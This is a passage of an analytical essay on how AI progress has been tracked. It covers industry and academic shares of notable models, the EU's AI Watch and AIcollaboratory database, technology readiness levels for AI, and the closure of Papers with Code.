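More recent figures show industry leading in notable models and academia leading in publications. Stanford HAI lists 95 notable AI models for 2025, of which 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, and one from academia alone. The list is hand-picked, but a gap of 87 to one is too large to be explained by how the models were chosen. Academia, however, produced 68.1% of the 2024 AI publications with known affiliations, while industry produced 11.5%. Industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited publications fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024.

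So industry dominates the building of leading models but not the writing of papers, partly because of cost. Industry increasingly dominates the computing power, large datasets and highly skilled researchers that modern AI depends on, according to MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. A university department can study a leading model even if it cannot afford to train one.

Another reason is that companies disclose less. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, observe that the main place to establish what a model can do has largely shifted from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts. A count of conference papers would miss most of this activity. AITopics should do better, because it collects news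 and blog posts. Its mix of sources makes decades harder to compare, but it helps in following what companies are doing now.

### Did general-purpose models reverse the trend?

The drift towards specific systems looks surprising in 2026, when the same language models can write essays, program computers and attempt physical chores such as loading a dishwasher. The models people download have changed accordingly. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, text embedders, classifiers and audio models accounted for nearly 70% of downloads among the most popular models in 2022, but less than 6% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Over the same period, text generation models rose from about 11% to 42%.

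A classifier does one job, such as sorting customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A text generator can do that and also summarise the reviews or reply to them. The download figures are an imperfect measure of generality, because they leave out models that companies keep on their own servers, and because image generators, which are fairly specialised, made up about a quarter of downloads in 2025. But the change in downloads is very large, and it runs against the trend in the facets.

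People can also now rank leading models on a common scale. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Such a scale would have made little sense for a chess program and a speech recogniser, which had no tests in common. A higher score is only indirect evidence of generality, because a model can raise its score by improving a lot at a few things.

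The leading systems have clearly become more general, but a new count of documents might not show it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that the number and variety of applications caused the drift towards the specific edge. If so, general-purpose models could make the drift stronger. When a law firm uses a chatbot to check contracts and a school uses the same chatbot to mark essays, newspapers may publish two stories about specific uses. Those stories would move the count towards the specific edge, even though the chatbot belongs near the general edge.

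Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warned against using their plots for forecasting, because some trends peak and others are cyclic. They were right, since anyone who had extended the generality trend in 2018 would have expected AI systems to become ever more specialised. They also worried that attention to trends reinforces whatever is already dominant. They proposed using the counts to find and support less popular but important areas, so that the field would be ready if the dominant approach stalled. The counts can show which areas are unpopular, but not which of those are important, because that depends on what AI will need later.

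## From an atlas of intelligence to the European Commission's AI Watch

Document counts measure how much people write about a topic, but learning what AI systems can do requires testing them and keeping the results where others can compare them. Around the time of the facets paper, four of its six authors also belonged to a larger group planning such a collection. In *Mapping Intelligence*, Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues called it an "atlas of intelligence" and wanted it to cover humans, other animals, AI systems, and mixtures such as a person with a digital assistant.

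### Maps with measurements in them

Bhatnagar and colleagues thought that most existing maps of minds either covered many kinds of mind without measuring them or measured only a few. A chart by Murray Shanahan arranges a wide range of minds by how human-like and how conscious they are, but the positions aren't based on measurements. Another chart shows how human children, chimpanzees and orangutans did on the same battery of physical and social tests, but it covers only these three kinds of ape.

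One of the maps they reproduce seems to avoid this trade-off because it is both broad and based on data, but the data are about public opinion. Psychologists asked people how much mind they ascribed to various beings, from robots to the dead, and reduced the answers to two dimensions, agency and experience. Giving a robot a sadder face might therefore change its position on the map without improving its abilities.

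They also object to charts that fix human performance at 100%. They call this a "Ptolemaic model" because it keeps humans at the centre, whereas the facets paper takes a Copernican view.

The atlas was to consist of an inventory of systems, a catalogue of tests and a store of results. Users would choose the dimensions and draw their own maps. A researcher could compare a rat's profile with an AI system's and see where they differed, instead of announcing that AI had reached the level of a rat.

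Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that few test batteries work across species or even across AI systems. A rat can run a maze but can't answer written questions, and the reverse is true of many language models. The researchers also leave the choice of dimensions to the user, because there is no consensus about which attributes matter most in the study of cognition. That is sensible for a research tool, but two users could draw very different maps from the same data, and the atlas would offer no way to tell which was better.

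### The AIcollaboratory

Bhatnagar and colleagues advised thinking big but starting small, and work on a smaller version soon began at the European Commission. In December 2018 the Commission launched AI Watch, which monitors the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), develops it. Martínez-Plumed, who had by then joined the JRC, worked with Emilia Gómez there and Hernández-Orallo in Valencia on a database called the AIcollaboratory.

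Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez (2020), in *Methodology to Monitor the Evolution of AI Technologies*, describe the same three parts as the atlas: an inventory, a test catalogue and a repository of results. The database organises each result by who (the system, such as a particular image classifier), what (the task, such as sorting small photographs into categories) and how (the testing apparatus). Systems and tasks also belong to larger groups, so a user can look up one program or a whole family of programs.

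*Tracking AI*, a 2020 conference paper by Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez, moves from tasks to abilities by treating capabilities as hidden variables that connect systems to tasks. Researchers can't observe a robot's navigation ability directly, but they can observe how it does in several mazes and infer the ability that best explains the results. The approach comes from item response theory, a method in psychological testing that estimates each test-taker's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The 2025 study of general scales used a curve similar to the one in item response theory, but took the difficulty from rubrics instead of inferring it from the results.

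This kind of inference needs systems that have taken the same tests. If one robot has run only mazes 1 and 2 and another only mazes 3 and 4, the second robot's higher score could mean that it is better or that its mazes were easier. On 25 November 2019 the AIcollaboratory held 1,800 agents (its word for systems), 581 tasks and 6,720 results. The results covered less than 1% of the more than one million possible pairs of agent and task, and averaged fewer than four per agent. Many of the missing pairs make no sense, such as a chess program and a French translation task. Even so, this is little data for estimating abilities. The general scales study avoided the problem by giving all its models the same questions.

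The gaps arose because the team collected results that others had published. One main source was Papers with Code, a free website that linked machine learning papers to their code and benchmark scores. This was a quick way to fill a database, but it made the AIcollaboratory much narrower than the atlas. The main sources were all repositories of AI and machine learning results, although the team still intended to cover natural intelligence.

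### Matching AI research to people's work

Abilities can also connect AI to jobs. *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues, 2020) links 59 work tasks, such as reading letters or lifting people, to 14 cognitive abilities, and links those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. The tasks came from two surveys of workers and an occupational database. Annotators marked an ability only if every instance of the task or benchmark inherently required it.

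The calculation from benchmarks to work tasks is

t = W R b

where b lists how much activity each benchmark attracts, R records which abilities each benchmark requires, W records which abilities each work task requires, and t is the resulting score for each work task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of activity goes to a benchmark that requires only vision and 40% to one that requires comprehension and communication. Vision gets 0.6, and the other two abilities get 0.2 each. Writing a letter, if it requires comprehension and communication, then scores 0.2, the average of the two.

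The researchers also ran the calculation in reverse, using the tasks of 119 occupations to rank benchmarks by how much they would matter for each occupation. These rankings had almost no relation to actual research activity. For nine occupations that they plotted, including doctors, waiters and office clerks, the rank correlations were between 0.085 and 0.142, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They answered the question in their title with "not yet".

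This answer doesn't really follow, because the correlations compare what researchers pay attention to with what workers do, and don't show whether AI could do the work. The study measures activity by counting AITopics documents about each benchmark, which is fair because there is no meaningful way to add a video game score to a translation score. But researchers might ignore a skill because machines mastered it years ago.

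The annotation rule probably also lowered the correlations. Reading a manual does not inherently require sight, because a blind person can read Braille, so vision counted for little in many jobs even though it attracts a lot of AI research. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues mention this as one of two possible explanations. The other is that many jobs need skills that AI researchers were neglecting.

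In the document counts, the board game Go accounted for about 17% of all benchmark activity between 2008 and 2018, roughly six times as much as CIFAR, a popular set of images for testing classifiers. Its trend was slightly downward, even though the program AlphaGo made the game famous in 2016. "Go" is also a common English verb, which could explain both the high share and the lack of a rise.

In the ranking of work tasks, reading and processing information came near the top, while lifting, manual dexterity and persuasion came near the bottom. The low rank of physical work is consistent with the 2026 humanoid test, in which language models still had trouble with laundry. But the researchers suspected that physical work ranked low because their list contained few robotics benchmarks, so its low rank may be correct only by coincidence.

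### Readiness and generality

A policymaker may care more about whether a technology works outside the laboratory than about research activity. *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) adapted a scale that NASA introduced for space technology. At technology readiness level (TRL) 1, researchers have observed only the basic principles. At TRL 4 the technology works in a laboratory, at TRL 7 a prototype works in its real setting, and at TRL 9 people are using the finished system.

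A single rating for "cleaning robots" would be misleading. Robot vacuum cleaners are at TRL 9, but a robot that lifts objects, cleans under them and puts them back while a dog runs about is much less ready. The researchers therefore drew charts with generality on the horizontal axis and readiness on the vertical. Each step to the right is supposed to include everything in the step before it. They rated the best system in the world at each step, because digital techniques spread quickly between companies.

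They drew charts for twelve technologies. These are the levels and ratings for machine translation:

| Level | What happens | TRL in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person translates with help from a computer | 9 |
| 2 | A computer translates and a person adjusts the text | 9 |
| 3 | A computer translates alone, at low quality | 9 |
| 4 | A computer translates alone, at high quality, in a restricted domain | 1 to 3 |
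| 5 | A computer translates alone, at high quality, in any domain | 1 |

Electronic dictionaries and translators' software belong to the first two levels. Google's translator is the main example of level 3, since it conveys the gist of a forum post or a manual. The researchers thought machines could not yet produce professional translations of complex texts, and they called level 5 a "utopia", with literature as the clearest obstacle.

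Readiness drops from 9 to 3 or below between levels 3 and 4. The researchers suggest that a steep drop may mean that fundamental research is needed, while a gentle slope may mean that the main ideas already exist. But this drop has little to do with generality. From level 1 to level 3, the human does less of the work. From level 3 to level 4, the quality rises and the range of texts narrows. Only the last step clearly increases generality. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues admit that the scale mixes autonomy and quality with generality, and say they kept it because it was already established and its top two levels were the most interesting.

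The evidence for the ratings is also uneven. The three authors cite Wikipedia for the claim that machine translation could not replace specialist translators. They describe the experts who reviewed the ratings as an independent panel, but 14 of the 16 worked for the European Commission or the Universitat Politècnica de València, as did the authors. They do call for a larger and wider group of experts, and they draw error bars where a rating is uncertain.

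The charts are most convincing as a warning to funders. If a call for proposals requires a high TRL, researchers have a reason to choose one convenient domain and tune their system to it. The project then reaches TRL 9 by giving up generality, and the result may be useless in other domains. This argument holds even if some of the ratings are off by a few levels.

Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies*, extended the set from twelve technologies to sixteen by adding image and sound generation, large language and multimodal models, logistics robots, and robots for inspection and maintenance. They gave language models high ratings for language tasks, but only TRL 3 to 5 for more complex tasks involving images, sound and the like, and TRL 1 to 3 for reasoning and common sense.

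The ratings for machine translation did not change, which is hard to reconcile with the new chapter on language models. There, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list translation among the things that OpenAI's GPT-3 could do in a way "almost indistinguishable from how a human would do it". Either that description was too generous, or the rating of TRL 3 or below for high-quality translation in a restricted domain was out of date.

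### What AI Watch took from the facets

This work cites the facets paper but does not use it as a method. *Tracking AI* cites it once, for one of the reasons why it is difficult to determine what AI can do: dominant approaches such as deep learning may be reducing the diversity of research. The 2020 readiness report cites it four times: twice on where the limits of AI lie, once on AITopics as a source of media coverage, and once on the difficulty of understanding, even in hindsight, why some technologies disappoint. The 2022 revision again cites it on the scope of AI. The methodology report does not cite it.

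None of these AI Watch publications uses the nine facets to classify systems or documents. The readiness reports sort technologies into seven subfields, such as perception, planning and communication, based on AI Watch's own definition of AI. These subfields resemble the subject categories that the facets paper was meant to go beyond.

Generality is the closest match in content, since it is both a facet and the horizontal axis of the readiness charts. However, the facet can compare any two systems, while each chart compares more and less demanding versions of one technology, so level 3 in translation is not equivalent to level 3 in face recognition. The labour study is the closest match in method. Like the facets paper, it counts AITopics documents by year and converts the counts to shares, but it does not cite that paper.

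The people, the archive and some of the ideas carried over to the Commission's work, but the framework did not. This is understandable, because a funder can act on knowing that a technology has reached TRL 7, but it is unclear how the Commission would use a finding that AI had become slightly more empirical.

### After Papers with Code

In 2020 the AIcollaboratory's creators worried about its survival because many such projects, they wrote, lack momentum, money or popularity and are "soon discontinued". To guard against this, *Tracking AI* proposed taking data from other projects, cooperating with them, and making the database part of AI Watch, which the creators thought ensured its stability.

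The first safeguard failed at Papers with Code. Facebook, now Meta, bought the website in December 2019, a month after the count of 6,720 results, and the site shut down on 24 July 2025, according to the online education company Coursera. A public archive of its data survives, but it has no results from after the closure. The web address now leads to a page of popular papers on Hugging Face, which does not replace the old leaderboards. Hugging Face has its own leaderboards, but they rank models that people can run through a standard evaluation, whereas Papers with Code collected whatever results researchers reported, across many more kinds of task.

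Niels (2026), a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, announced an attempt to revive the site at a new address. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and Niels checks the results. When it was announced, the new site covered only selected high-impact papers. Someone who said they had managed Papers with Code at Meta replied that the company had let the original "rot". Automated reading should make the new version much less work to maintain, but it could still be neglected as the original was, because it depends on one person to check the results.

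The second safeguard helped the institution more than the database. A May 2026 copy of the AI Watch website still lists the AIcollaboratory as a tool but gives no date for its latest data. The methodology report included a commitment to yearly updates. The undated listing is poor evidence that anyone is still adding results, and a main source of new results is no longer available.

AI Watch has shifted, at least in part, from collecting benchmark scores to assessing which scores can be trusted. On its *AI Watch* page, updated in November 2025, the Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes AI Watch as a hub for its AI research. JRC staff had advised on the EU's AI Act, and their current work includes benchmarking methods and the categorisation of general-purpose models.

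The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises a review of about 110 studies, in which the centre's researchers found nine reasons for caution about benchmarks. Many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to, and some do not clearly define what that is. Companies use benchmarks to advertise their models, which discourages self-criticism. Competition for the top score can take priority over the insight a test was meant to provide, and models improve so fast that some tests soon become too easy to be useful. The researchers recommend thorough documentation, clearly defined tasks and metrics, and tests that change over time so that developers cannot prepare for them.

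The AIcollaboratory's creators had anticipated part of this in the readiness report, where they noted the risk of overfitting to a benchmark. They also considered a face recognition system that scores 70%. If most of its errors are on noisy pictures, the score may show only that the system is ready for clear ones. They suggested requiring something like 99% before treating a result as proof of readiness, and left the details for later. A stricter threshold would deal with the noisy pictures, but not with a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, because a system can score 99% on that too.
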